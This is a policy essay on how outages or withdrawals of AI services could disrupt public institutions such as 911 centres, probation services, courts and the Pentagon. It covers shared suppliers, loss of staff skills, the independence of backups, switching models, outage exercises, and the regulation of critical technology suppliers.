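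The federal AI inventory leaves out the Defense Department. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget, also does not require agencies to list every use of common commercial products. A chatbot with 10,000 users may therefore have no entry of its own, while a small research tool has one. Growth figures are also unreliable. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 in a year, which the agency attributed to fuller reporting.

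Eleven federal agencies reported 32 uses of generative AI in 2023 and 282 in 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). This growth is more relevant to outages than the total for all AI uses, because generative AI includes the chatbots and drafting tools that usually run on rented inference.

### Non-emergency calls and probation notes

Some 911 centres use AI to answer their non-emergency lines, which can give them capacity they would otherwise lack. In Lake County, Indiana, an AI call-taker handled more than 35,000 calls within months during a critical staffing shortage, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). GovTech reported that a centre in Washington state had about 34 full-time employees when it could have used 42, and that 60 to 70 per cent of its calls came in on the non-emergency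 line.

Estimates of how many of these calls AI can handle vary. *Aurelian Call Assistant*, from the Washington centre SECOMM, cites an average of 74 per cent at similar agencies. *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025), from the US government's telecoms agency, NTIA, reports that AI cut non-emergency calls by up to 40 per cent at one centre and by an average of 36 per cent at another.

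Suppose 65 of every 100 calls are non-emergency. If AI handles 74 per cent of those, staff take 52 of the 100 calls, and an outage nearly doubles their work. If it handles 36 per cent, staff take 77 calls, and an outage adds about 30 per cent to their work.

However, only 35 of the 100 calls are emergencies, so staff who normally take 52 calls can answer every emergency call if other callers wait. Before they had AI, dispatchers in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, put non-emergency callers on hold when a 911 call came in, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. A centre can cover an average day's emergencies during an outage as long as AI takes only non-emergency calls and the centre keeps enough staff for the calls AI doesn't take.

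The greater danger is an urgent call on the wrong line. Metro Wire reports that in Portage County, Wisconsin, the AI transfers a call to dispatchers if it identifies a need for them. Without the AI, an urgent caller could be on hold behind people with routine questions, and dispatchers would not know whom to answer first.

Probation officers in England and Wales supervise offenders in the community and must keep a record of each meeting. More than 12,000 of them can use Justice Transcribe, which turns a recording of the meeting into notes. The Ministry of Justice counted over 1.5 million meetings in which officers had used it by 14 September 2026, up from over 1.2 million on 29 July, or roughly 9,000 meetings each working day between those dates.

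The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) assumes that Justice Transcribe saves ten minutes a meeting, but warns that this figure is illustrative. On that assumption, a one-day outage would add about 1,500 hours of work, or seven or eight minutes per officer. Probation officers could cope with that, so they could do without the tool for a short time, but losing it for a year would be harder to manage.

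### When every case must go through AI

The clearest example of a required AI tool is in the Indian state of Kerala. Onmanorama (2025) reported that all trial courts there have had to use a transcription tool called Adalat.AI to record witness testimony since 1 November 2025. If the tool has technical problems, a court may ask for permission to use another approved one.

Kerala's courts must use the AI tool because of a rule, not because they can't work without it. Bar and Bench's *Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool* (2025) explains that judges used to write down testimony themselves or dictate it to a typist. The High Court could allow that again within hours, provided judges and typists were still used to doing it.

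When many people in New Orleans call 911 about one incident, an AI agent asks each caller whether they are calling about it. Callers who say yes can get information, and the others go to a person (Tyler, 2026, *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls*). The AI's role is narrower than early coverage implied. It screens some duplicate calls about vehicle crashes, and only when human call-takers are unavailable, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026).

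For those callers, AI is briefly a required step, and they can wait only minutes. Anthropic's service for other companies' programs was down for 0.54 per cent of the time in the summer of 2026. If the AI were down for the same share of a year and such surges filled 2 per cent of it, the two would overlap for just under an hour a year. The overlap could be longer if the storm that caused the crashes also damaged power or network lines. When the AI fails, callers face a longer wait if the phone system sends them to the ordinary queue, but their calls are lost if it leaves them with an AI agent that does not answer.

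### The argument for paralysis

The case that an AI outage could cause institutional paralysis rests on five premises:

1. Several institutions rely on the same supply of inference.
2. That supply will at some point fail for longer than their tolerable outages.
3. Their staff cannot do the work without it.
4. Their backup arrangements fail too, or are too small.
5. The bodies that would compensate are hit at the same time.

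An AI outage could paralyse several institutions only if all five conditions held for the same urgent tasks on the same day, so separate evidence for each condition is not enough. General assistants, for example, are the best evidence that institutions share suppliers, but they are also the tools that staff can most easily do without.

### Do institutions share the same supply?

Many public institutions rely at least partly on the same company's AI models. The COPS Office, a US Justice Department agency that supports local police, reports that Draft One, a tool for writing police reports, is based on OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Ministry of Justice in London has a version of ChatGPT for organisations, and the US military added one to GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026. A flaw in OpenAI's models could therefore affect an American police force, a British ministry and the Pentagon at the same time.

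A failure of OpenAI's servers might not affect all three, because government versions can run separately from the public service. Claude for Government, for instance, had no recorded downtime during Claude's August outages. According to the COPS Office, some police forces also use a competitor of Draft One that runs on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models.

Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* describes Justice Transcribe as "a secure, internally managed system". Internal management gives the ministry more control over the application, but an institution can manage an application itself and still rent the model or the computers it runs on.

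One objection is that institutions adopt AI at different speeds, so few will depend on it at once. Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that adoption varies significantly among US agencies. According to Rogelberg, five large agencies accounted for more than half of the uses reported over three years, while 11 small ones accounted for 2 per cent of the uses reported in 2025. Adoption also varies among police forces. Proof News found that Kennewick, Washington, had bought Axon's AI features but not turned them on, and that Pima County, Arizona, had rejected a $45 million contract.

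Uneven adoption gives protection, but that protection can disappear quickly. Suppose an area has five institutions that can help one another, and each has the same independent chance of needing AI for an urgent task. If that chance is 20 per cent, the probability that at least three need it is about 6 per cent. The probability rises to 50 per cent if each institution's chance is 50 per cent, and to 94 per cent if it is 80 per cent. Institutions that buy AI together would become widely dependent on it sooner. The ministry gave Justice Transcribe to all probation officers within two months in early 2026 and is exploring its use in prisons, courts and policing, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI transcription tool saves probation officers time* (2026).

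### Would an outage last too long?

Most recorded AI outages ended within hours, and most public uses of AI can wait that long. A court can adjourn a witness's testimony until the next morning, and probation officers can type up notes themselves. Copilot was down for longer in November 2026, almost 24 hours, but its loss was probably a small part of the harm from that outage because staff had also lost their email.

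This objection is weaker for urgent tasks. A seven-hour outage is far too long for an emergency call and may be too long for a protection order. An outage could therefore paralyse several institutions if they came to need AI for such tasks, even if outages got no longer. The objection also doesn't apply to withdrawals, such as the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic's products, because a withdrawal can last indefinitely.

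### Can staff do the work without AI?

An institution may lose this ability because it has too few staff or because they lack the skills. AI has not yet led to a general reduction in public staffing, at least in Britain, where the National Audit Office reports that the public sector workforce has risen to 6.2 million. But the government expects digital technology and AI to save £45 billion a year, equal to 17 per cent of the £260 billion it spends on public sector staff, although the savings need not all come from jobs.

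A staff shortage can be mistaken for dependence on AI, as in the probation service. In July 2025, the service was 3,150 people short of its target of about 15,000 staff for managing sentences, and it was looking to AI to raise productivity, according to Professional Security. The Ministry of Justice (2026) forecasts that the AI tool Justice Transcribe will save around 450,000 hours a year. At 1,600 working hours per person, that equals about 280 full-time staff, or 9 per cent of the shortage. Losing the tool would leave the service only slightly more overstretched and would not bring it to a sudden stop.

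An institution becomes dependent on AI when it cuts posts or takes on more work because it has AI. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told investors that understaffed police departments were moving money from hiring to technology, and that at least half of a department's workload could be automated. He has an interest in saying so, and the president of the sheriff's deputies' union in Pima County called the workload claim "absurd". The Manchester study is another reason for doubt. A department that cut posts because it expected AI to save time might find that it saved none, and would then be short of officers even while the AI was working.

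In a more extreme example from the Defense Department, chief technology officer Emil Michael described using AI to draft reports to Congress in five hours instead of 200. If an office cut its staff to match, it could write only one in 40 of its reports without AI. The harm would be limited because Congress can wait for an annual report, but the same loss of capacity would be dangerous in a task that must be done within hours.

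Evidence on lost skill is more limited. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent users in South Korea to go without AI chatbots for four working days. The ten who completed the study wrote 200 diary entries and then gave interviews. During those days, they worked more slowly, accepted lower standards, and postponed or dropped some tasks. One student had only ever written code with ChatGPT's help and doubted she could do it alone.

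The participants also understood their work better without AI, and some got more useful help from other people. The study had no comparison group, most participants were students, and the researchers chose people who relied heavily on AI. Participants knew when they could use AI again, so postponing work was often sensible. Officials might also postpone work in an outage they expected to end by the afternoon, but they could not postpone urgent tasks.

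However, call-centre workers studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues still handled chats faster when their AI assistant failed than they had before they got it, so they seem to have learned from using it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) treats this result as an exception in a field that mostly measures what people produce while they have the tool. The finding may not carry over to tools that do a whole task, since a person who only approves finished notes gets less practice in writing them.

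*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how human capacity can decline through "anticipatory disinvestment". If people expect AI to take over a task, employers have less reason to train staff for it and workers have less reason to learn it. The resulting shortage of skilled people increases the need for automation, which further discourages training. Skills can therefore start to disappear before AI can do the job well.

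They make this argument about the economy as a whole. Their discussion of governments is mainly about citizens losing influence over a state that no longer needs them as taxpayers, soldiers or officials. But they also argue that efficiency and competition will push states to replace officials with AI, which would give public employers the same reasons not to train people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* offers a mechanism but does not measure lost skill in any public body. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But an office could come to depend on AI without such progress. It could stop training people to take notes because of the tools it already has, and then struggle if those tools failed.

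Staff turnover gives a rough idea of how quickly knowledge of a manual procedure would disappear from an office. If a tenth of staff leave each year and their replacements never learn the procedure, 41 per cent of staff will not know it after five years and 65 per cent after ten. Most staff in an office that adopted AI in 2025 or 2026 still remember working without it. This is one reason today's outages may look less harmful than later ones of the same length. Regular practice would prevent the loss of knowledge but would take some working time.

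### Would the backups fail too?

An institution that loses its usual AI can switch to another model or do the work by hand. Switching is easy for someone using a general assistant. GenAI.mil, for example, offered only Gemini until it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, so its users can now switch between models from three companies. But they reach all three through one platform, and a fault there could block them all.

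Another provider may also be down. On 3 September 2026, three days after GenAI.mil added its new models, the public versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at the same time. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called this unusual. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reported that the companies had identified no common cause, but it left open whether the three services shared a hidden dependency. There is no sign that the military versions failed.

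When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are reported "down" at the same time, it is hard to tell from the timing alone whether the failures share a cause. If each service is down 0.54 per cent of the time, for two hours on average and independently of the others, all three will be down together about once in 480 years, so coincidence would be very unlikely. But if the count includes minor problems, and these make disruption ten times as common, all three will overlap about twice a year. Such reports are therefore weak evidence of a shared cause unless we know how serious each problem was. Users leaving one service may also have overloaded the next.

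Specialised tools are harder to replace than chatbots. A police officer using Draft One cannot choose a different model if Axon has not provided one, and a Kerala court needs permission to use a different tool. For these institutions the main backup is manual work, which does not depend on any AI company. An officer can type a report on any working computer, and a judge can record testimony with a pen. Some automatic backups would fail in the same outage, but most of the manual ones that public bodies still have would not.

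An outage that takes down other services as well as AI is harder to work around. During the Microsoft outage of November 2026, an official without Copilot could still have written a summary, but might have been unable to email it or discuss it in Teams.

### Would the bodies that could help fail as well?

If only AI fails, telephones, vehicles, buildings and most records remain available. A court can still hear an urgent application, a hospital can accept ambulances, and a legislature can meet. These bodies would work somewhat more slowly, but they could still take over tasks or intervene.

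Emergency call centres are again the most plausible exception. The AI agents in Lake County and La Crosse County are both called Ava, so they may be the same product. If neighbouring centres used the same product and it failed, each would have more calls for its staff to answer just when the others needed help. In the example of 100 calls, a centre with staff for 52 could answer 17 calls beyond its own 35 emergencies. If it used all 17 for its neighbour's emergencies, all its own non-emergency callers would be left on hold.

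An AI outage alone could not yet paralyse several institutions. A failure at a large cloud company or office software supplier could disable both AI and the institutions that might compensate for its loss, but most of the harm would probably come from losing email, records or telephones.

### What would make the premises hold

On this evidence, an AI outage today could delay a lot of work but could not paralyse several institutions, mainly because people can still do the urgent tasks themselves and neighbouring institutions can still help. Both conditions could change even if AI failed no more often than it does now.

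| Premise | Does it hold now? | Change that would make it hold more widely |
|---|---|---|
| Shared supply | Yes for many assistants, unclear for specialised tools | Neighbouring urgent services buy tools that run on the same model and host |
| Outage too long | No for most present uses | AI becomes necessary for tasks that can wait only minutes or hours |
| Staff cannot do the work | Rarely | Offices cut posts or accept more cases because of AI, and new staff never learn the manual procedure |
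| Backups fail or are too small | Sometimes for other models, rarely for manual work | Offices abolish manual procedures, or rules forbid them |
| Compensating bodies hit too | No, unless other services also fail | Those bodies need the same AI to take on extra work |

Emergency call centres are the first place to watch, because their work can wait only minutes and many centres are short of staff. Centres that use AI on non-emergency lines still have people handle everything urgent. If a centre let AI take ordinary emergency calls and cut staff accordingly, its remaining dispatchers might be unable to answer every emergency call during an outage. A regional agency that did this for several centres at once would also leave neighbouring centres unable to help.

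Courts could become more dependent on AI through a change of procedure. The British government plans to test AI assistants for Crown Court judges that would analyse case material and identify cases ready for trial, according to Scottish Legal News' *Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*. The assistant is optional as long as judges can still decide from the papers whether a case is ready. If courts began to schedule only cases that the AI had marked as ready, it would become a required step in every Crown Court. A one-day outage would still do little harm, because courts schedule most trials well in advance, but if the assistant were withdrawn for months, courts might not have enough staff to prepare cases by hand.

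## Backup arrangements and how to test their independence

The Microsoft outage of November 2026 affected email, Teams and, according to Heaton, Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing devices. An office that had lost email and Teams might therefore also have had trouble using Intune to send instructions to everyone's laptops.

A backup arrangement is independent of the main system if no single plausible fault disables both. A backup may meet this test for some faults but not others. Paper forms in a courthouse, for example, protect against an email outage but may burn in the same fire as the computers. Deciding which faults are plausible takes judgement, but a sensible minimum is to include every kind that has already stopped a similar institution. For a court, that now includes a defective security update, the loss of a cloud region, ransomware, a data centre fire and an order to stop using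 a supplier.

### Two AI routes behind one sign-in service

Suppose an office can reach AI by two routes that use different models on different clouds. Each route is down 0.5 per cent of the time from its own causes. If those causes are independent, both are down at once 0.0025 per cent of the time, or 13 minutes a year.

Now suppose staff log in to both through one sign-in service, which is down 0.05 per cent of the time. If s is the downtime of the sign-in service and p that of each route, the office has no AI for a share of the time equal to

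s + (1 − s)p²

This comes to about 0.0525 per cent, or 4.6 hours a year, which is 21 times as much.

| Arrangement | Share of time without AI | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| One route | 0.55 per cent | 48 hours |
| Two routes, one sign-in service | 0.0525 per cent | 4.6 hours |
| Three routes, one sign-in service | 0.05 per cent | 4.4 hours |
| Two routes, each with its own sign-in service | 0.003 per cent | 16 minutes |

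A third route would reduce the office's downtime by only 13 minutes a year, while a second sign-in service would reduce it by more than four hours. The shared part causes most of the joint downtime whenever s is larger than p². This is usually the case because few services are down for less than 13 minutes a year.

The second route cuts the office's downtime by about 90%, even though both routes use the same sign-in service, so it may well be worth buying. But the sign-in service causes nearly all the remaining downtime, and when it fails, other institutions that use it lose access to AI at the same time.

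### Tracing what the main system and the backup share

The simplest check is to list everything each route needs and look for items on both lists. *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service* proposes software that does this for cloud systems before they fail, by collecting information about their networks and other dependencies. Wright (2015), in slides on that proposal, defines a "risk group" as a set of components whose simultaneous failure can stop a service. In the example, the two AI routes together form one risk group, and the sign-in service forms another by itself. The backup is not independent if a plausible fault can disable a single component that forms a risk group by itself.

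Comparing lists of components will miss separate ones that share a flaw, such as the two generator controllers at Google's London site, so the lists should include each component's make, version and location. The lists also depend on what suppliers disclose. For example, Anthropic did not name the cloud company behind one of its faults in August 2026.

The lists also go out of date. Zhai, Chen and colleagues, in *Check before You Change*, point out that an update can introduce a shared dependency into a service that had none, and that earlier auditing tools were too slow to check frequent updates. They built a faster one for cloud companies. A public body cannot run such a tool on its suppliers' systems, but it can compare its lists again whenever it changes a contract, a host or the way staff log in.

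### What each backup survives

The costs in this table are rough judgements.

| Backup | What it survives | What it may not survive | Extra cost | Usual hidden link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second zone | Loss of power or cooling at one site | Faults in software that serves the whole region | About half as much capacity again, with three zones | The region's control plane |
| Second region | Loss of a region | A suspended account, or a fault in the supplier's worldwide systems | About double, if it is always running | Sign-in and web addresses |
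| Second cloud | Failure or withdrawal of one cloud company | A fault in the institution's own software | More than double, because staff must know both | Sign-in and security software |
| Second AI model | Failure or withdrawal of one model | Errors that both models make | Testing and reserved capacity | The application, gateway or cloud |
| Open-weight model on the institution's own machines | Failure or withdrawal of an outside AI supplier | Fire, a power cut or ransomware in the building | Chips and specialists | Case files stored in the cloud |
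| Separate communication channel | Loss of email | Loss of the channel's own network | Low | Telephone numbers stored in the email system |
| Paper and trained staff | Most computer failures | More work than staff can do by hand | Time to practise | Forms and manuals stored on computers |

A second region takes much more work than a second zone. Gremlin, a company that sells reliability tests, explains that virtual servers on Amazon's EC2 and the templates for starting them each belong to one region. Customers who want a second region therefore have to build and maintain a second set of servers and templates. The data in the second region may also be out of date. In October 2025, copies of DynamoDB tables outside the Virginia region remained available, but AWS reports that they did not fully catch up until 09:32 UTC, almost three hours after the fault began. A protection order saved in the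 Virginia region just before the fault might have been missing from the copy a judge consulted elsewhere.

Telephones were the main substitute for email in November 2026. Kerner (2026) reports in *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack* that the outage also disrupted businesses that were not Microsoft customers, and that recovery plans need to cover dependencies outside an organisation's own systems. A court should therefore find out how the police and the prison would contact it, as well as how it would contact them.

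Staff and the public also need to know that a message on an unfamiliar channel is genuine. Heaton advises businesses to warn colleagues about fake outage notices. During the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, some American state and local governments set up temporary websites, according to the Center for Internet Security. People may reasonably take an unfamiliar web address for a fraud, so it's better to choose and publish the address beforehand.

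A second AI model can answer when the first is down, but it is a poor check on whether the first was right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In a test on Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but a court would have had no way of knowing which one.

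### Open-weight models on an institution's own machines

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it up, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) notes that customers can run models such as GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi on their own hardware, but not Claude Opus or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of American public defenders, reports that some recent open models run on common laptops, but that defenders' offices would need their own technical experts.

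An open-weight model is not an independent backup if it runs in the same place as the main model. The city of Amsterdam tested open-weight models for *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) on machines in its Microsoft Azure cloud, which it also used to access the commercial models. This setup was sensible for comparing them, but a city that used it for backup could lose both kinds of model in one Azure outage.

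Local models can be good enough for some public-sector tasks if somebody has prepared them. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) tested a local and a commercial model on identifying passages that reveal internal deliberation, which officials may withhold when answering freedom-of-information requests. The test used 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents, of which 1,291 were deliberative. The local model, Qwen3.5 9B, ran on a single graphics card, and the commercial one was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model suited to large volumes. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

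| Model and prompt | Deliberative sentences found | Other sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Local model, simple question | 591 (46 per cent) | About 240 |
| Local model, reasoning steps and hard examples | 1,033 (80 per cent) | About 870 |
| Gemini, simple question | 1,043 (81 per cent) | About 840 |
| Gemini, reasoning steps and hard examples | 981 (76 per cent) | About 780 |

An office that switched from Gemini to the local model during an outage and kept the simple question as its prompt would have missed about 700 sensitive sentences instead of about 250. With the longer prompt, the local model nearly matched Gemini. But that prompt made Gemini miss more sentences, so the office would need a separate prompt for each model.

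*Breaking Bureaucracy* (Baratov, van Stein and Verberne, 2026) found that the best open-weight model tested on another legal task, judging what a contract implies, was right 81.2 per cent of the time. A person still has to check the answers if nearly a fifth are wrong, and that person may be busy during an outage.

An institution also needs enough electricity to run the model. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) compared models for the German public sector and found that their estimated energy use varied 63-fold, and that models with similar performance may have very different running costs. A model that uses less energy may be the better backup even if it is slightly less accurate, because it is more likely to keep running on a small emergency generator.

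### Why switching models takes more than a new address

The clearest test of switching suppliers came from the US government. According to Fortune (2026), President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase them out.

The State Department quickly switched its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). It asked staff who had built custom assistants on Claude to move them by 6 March, a week after the order. But GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024 and Claude's in June 2025, so on its own the new model would have lacked information about the 13 months in between. FedScoop reported that two NASA chatbots, one in trial use and one planned, had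 no clear alternative to switch to immediately.

The Defense Department took much longer. On 17 March, its chief AI officer said it would need more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products used in military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In September, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said the move was about 90 per cent complete (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department stopped using Claude by early October, missing its end-of-August target by more than a month because several systems had Claude built into them, according to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, which cites BBC coverage. Michael told Vincent it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of the dispute.

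Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* helps explain the delay. Staff had to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and any replacement needed security approval, although a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on the military's classified networks, called it "simple to swap out the models". Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

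Kahn also worried that after a switch, users might keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. People who have worked with one model for months know which of its answers need a second look. Giving the backup model some of the office's routine work every month could reduce this risk.

In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe the technical work their employer, Verint, did to replace the model behind a system that helps call-centre staff answer questions. The system handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint began with 11 candidates that had passed its checks on privacy, bias, licensing and cost. It rejected two because they could not reliably produce the format the rest of the software required, three because it could not be confident that they were more accurate than the old model, and one because it was too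 slow.

That left five, and Verint had to adopt two of them to cover all its regions and the customers who needed to process files. The old prompt worked "surprisingly well" on the new models, and attempts to improve it brought no clear gain. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a slightly less encouraging result. Across 11 models, accuracy fell by 1.4 per cent on average when a prompt tuned for one model was used on another.

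These results are compatible with the much larger differences in the freedom-of-information test. Verint told the model to answer only from documents supplied with the question, whereas Larooij and Graus's simple question relied on the model's prior knowledge of what counts as deliberative. A ministry can't tell in advance which case its work resembles, so it has to test the backup on that work. A German ministry could start with *MÖVE* (2026), a set of public-sector tests that covers summaries, questions about a text and invented information.

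Even a fully tested backup is useless if the provider has no spare capacity. AI chips are scarce, so the institution needs to reserve capacity before an outage.

### Measured tests of automatic switching

A gateway can switch models without anyone noticing if the new model receives the earlier conversation. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) simulated 750 failures in which a gateway switched from an OpenAI model to one of Anthropic's. Each conversation began with a fact, such as a preference for Thai food, and ended with a question about it, at which point the first model failed. When the gateway forwarded the whole conversation, the second model answered correctly in 744 cases (99.2 per cent). When the gateway forwarded only the last message, the second model never answered correctly.

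The test shows that a different company's model can pick up a conversation. The comparison is less dramatic than it sounds, because a gateway scores zero only if it discards the conversation, which programs normally send in full with every request. Pandey and Singh also work for a company that sells gateways.

The failures during development matter more for public bodies. When an early version of the test software handled 100 conversations at once, it mixed them up, and the backup model received fragments of other people's conversations. Only about 28 per cent of the answers were correct. In a benefits office, the same fault could put one claimant's details into another's file.

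Pandey and Singh also tried a free version of Gemini as a backup, which accepted only 15 requests a minute. At that rate, 100 simultaneous requests take almost seven minutes even in an orderly queue. Instead, all the rejected programs waited two seconds and tried again together, until the system collapsed. Longer, randomly varied waits solved the problem, which a test with one user would not have revealed.

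### How to run an outage exercise

A sound exercise has five steps:

1. List the urgent tasks and the tolerable outage for each.
2. Trace what each task needs, including sign-in, telephones, records and other institutions.
3. Switch off the usual service for a set time that is longer than the shortest tolerable outage.
4. Count how many cases staff complete, how long each takes and how many contain errors.
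5. Repeat the exercise with partner institutions on the same day.

Switching off a service for a test could harm people, so the institution should begin with copies of closed cases and decide beforehand when to stop. In tests of cloud systems, Gremlin automatically ends the test if the service stops responding, restores normal operation and records the result as a failure. A 911 centre could have one team work on paper while another keeps using its computers and takes over if callers start to wait.

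Even if staff complete all 30 urgent cases in an exercise, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If ten courts follow the same procedure and pool 300 successful cases, this upper limit falls to about 1 per cent.

Regular tests matter because a backup can break without anyone noticing. Suppose this happens once every two years on average, and staff repair the backup whenever a test reveals a fault. The backup would then be broken about 21 per cent of the time with yearly tests and about 2 per cent of the time with monthly tests.

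Partners need to join the test on the same day because they may all be counting on the same help. Suppose three hospitals each plan to send 20 patients to a fourth, which has room for 25. Each plan works when its hospital tests it alone, but together they would send 60 patients to 25 places. The same can happen with spare cloud capacity, temporary staff or the only court in the area with a fax machine.

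The exercise should also cover the return to normal, when staff enter paper records and the computers work through the backlog. After its October 2025 outage, AWS began building tests of how its server-management program recovers. Repairs after an exercise also need care because they can temporarily remove a protection, as repairs did before Google's London power failure.

An institution can test its backups by blocking its own connection to Microsoft, but the telephone company's connection will still work, so the test will not reveal whether the telephones depend on Microsoft too. A real outage can reveal such dependencies if somebody records what happened. During an outage in July 2024, the Center for Internet Security tracked the effects on 911 centres and checked that their backup procedures were working.

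### The case against duplicating everything

The first objection is cost. Probation officers in England and Wales could easily manage a day without their AI note-taking tool, so a second supplier, with its own tests and reserved capacity, would waste money unless officers could no longer write notes themselves.

Duplication also adds parts that can fail, but this is a fairly weak objection when the concern is total downtime. If the office in the earlier example used a gateway to switch between its two AI routes, the gateway would have to be down for about 44 hours a year before the office had more downtime than with one route and no gateway.

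Faults that appear only during a failure are more worrying. *FailureAtlas* describes a gateway that counts requests in progress but does not reduce the count when a provider returns an error. During an outage, the count rises until the gateway blocks all requests, including those to the backup, and it keeps blocking them after the outage ends. Another gateway fault merges separate instructions to a model's tools into one meaningless instruction and reports success.

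Automatic failover also made the Microsoft outage worse. AWS's own failover removed working machines in October 2025, and AWS then decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer can take out of service. Institutions that build automatic switching need a similar limit, or a person who can turn the switching off.

The strongest objection to a second supplier is security. An office with two suppliers can keep working if either one does, but its files stay secret only if both protect them. If each has a 1 per cent chance a year of a breach, a second supplier that holds the same files roughly doubles the chance of a leak. Even one outside supplier is too many for some documents, and Larooij and Graus note that sending uncleared government papers to an outside company's AI is often legally or politically unacceptable.

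Full duplication makes sense mainly for tasks that can wait only minutes or hours and that people can't do by hand. For most other urgent tasks, a telephone line on a separate network and a supply of printed forms are cheaper, need no gateway, and don't give another company a copy of the case files.

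## Public rules for suppliers on which many institutions depend

A county court can print its own forms and pay for a separate telephone line. But it sees only its own contracts, so it can't tell whether the police and the hospital have bought backups that depend on the same company. If they have, those backups could fail together, and nobody who signs one of the contracts is responsible for that shared risk.

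Suppliers also pay little compensation under their contracts for the harm an outage causes. Suppose a court pays £10 a month for each of 200 email accounts, and its supplier refunds half a month's fee if the service works less than 99 per cent of the time that month. A 24-hour outage in a 30-day month reduces availability to 96.7 per cent, so the court gets £1,000. The refund is the same whether the outage delays a newsletter or a protection order, and whether or not the police also lose their email.

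A national government could in principle see the overlap, but the British government does not yet have the information to do so. On 13 November 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, complained that the government could not tell her committee how much it spent on IT or with whom (UK Parliament, *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages*, 2026). Stan (2026) adds in *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* that nearly every British public body depends on large American cloud companies whose systems the government cannot fully see inside.

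### Oversight of suppliers to finance

Financial regulators have done the most to deal with shared suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, test their systems and report major incidents.

The EU's three financial supervisory authorities used these registers to identify critical suppliers, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. They designated 19 companies as critical on 18 November 2025. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg among them. The criteria include how much harm a supplier's failure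 would do and how easily customers could replace the supplier.

One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each supplier. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes. If a supplier withholds information, the authority can charge it a penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The maximum penalty is therefore about half a per cent of a year's turnover.

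The charge does not apply to a supplier that merely rejects a recommendation, but national regulators can then, as a last resort, tell banks to stop using that supplier. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control this gives regulators over American cloud companies.

Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures recorded in the first annual incident report under DORA, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). There seems to be no comparable figure for courts or police forces.

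Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury designated Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle from 13 July 2026 and added five more on 17 November (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). Designated suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). Regulators can also set requirements for resilience tests (Thomas, *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*).

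The main sanctions are public criticism and limits on what a supplier may sell to financial firms. Such limits are hard to use against a large cloud company, because cutting it off from the banks would cause the kind of disruption the regime is meant to prevent.

Microsoft had been under this regime for four months when its email failed in November, too short a time to judge the regime's effect. According to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, oversight covers only services to finance. Courts may still benefit if a supplier improves servers that courts share with banks. But they could be worse off if the supplier restored its regulated customers first during an outage.

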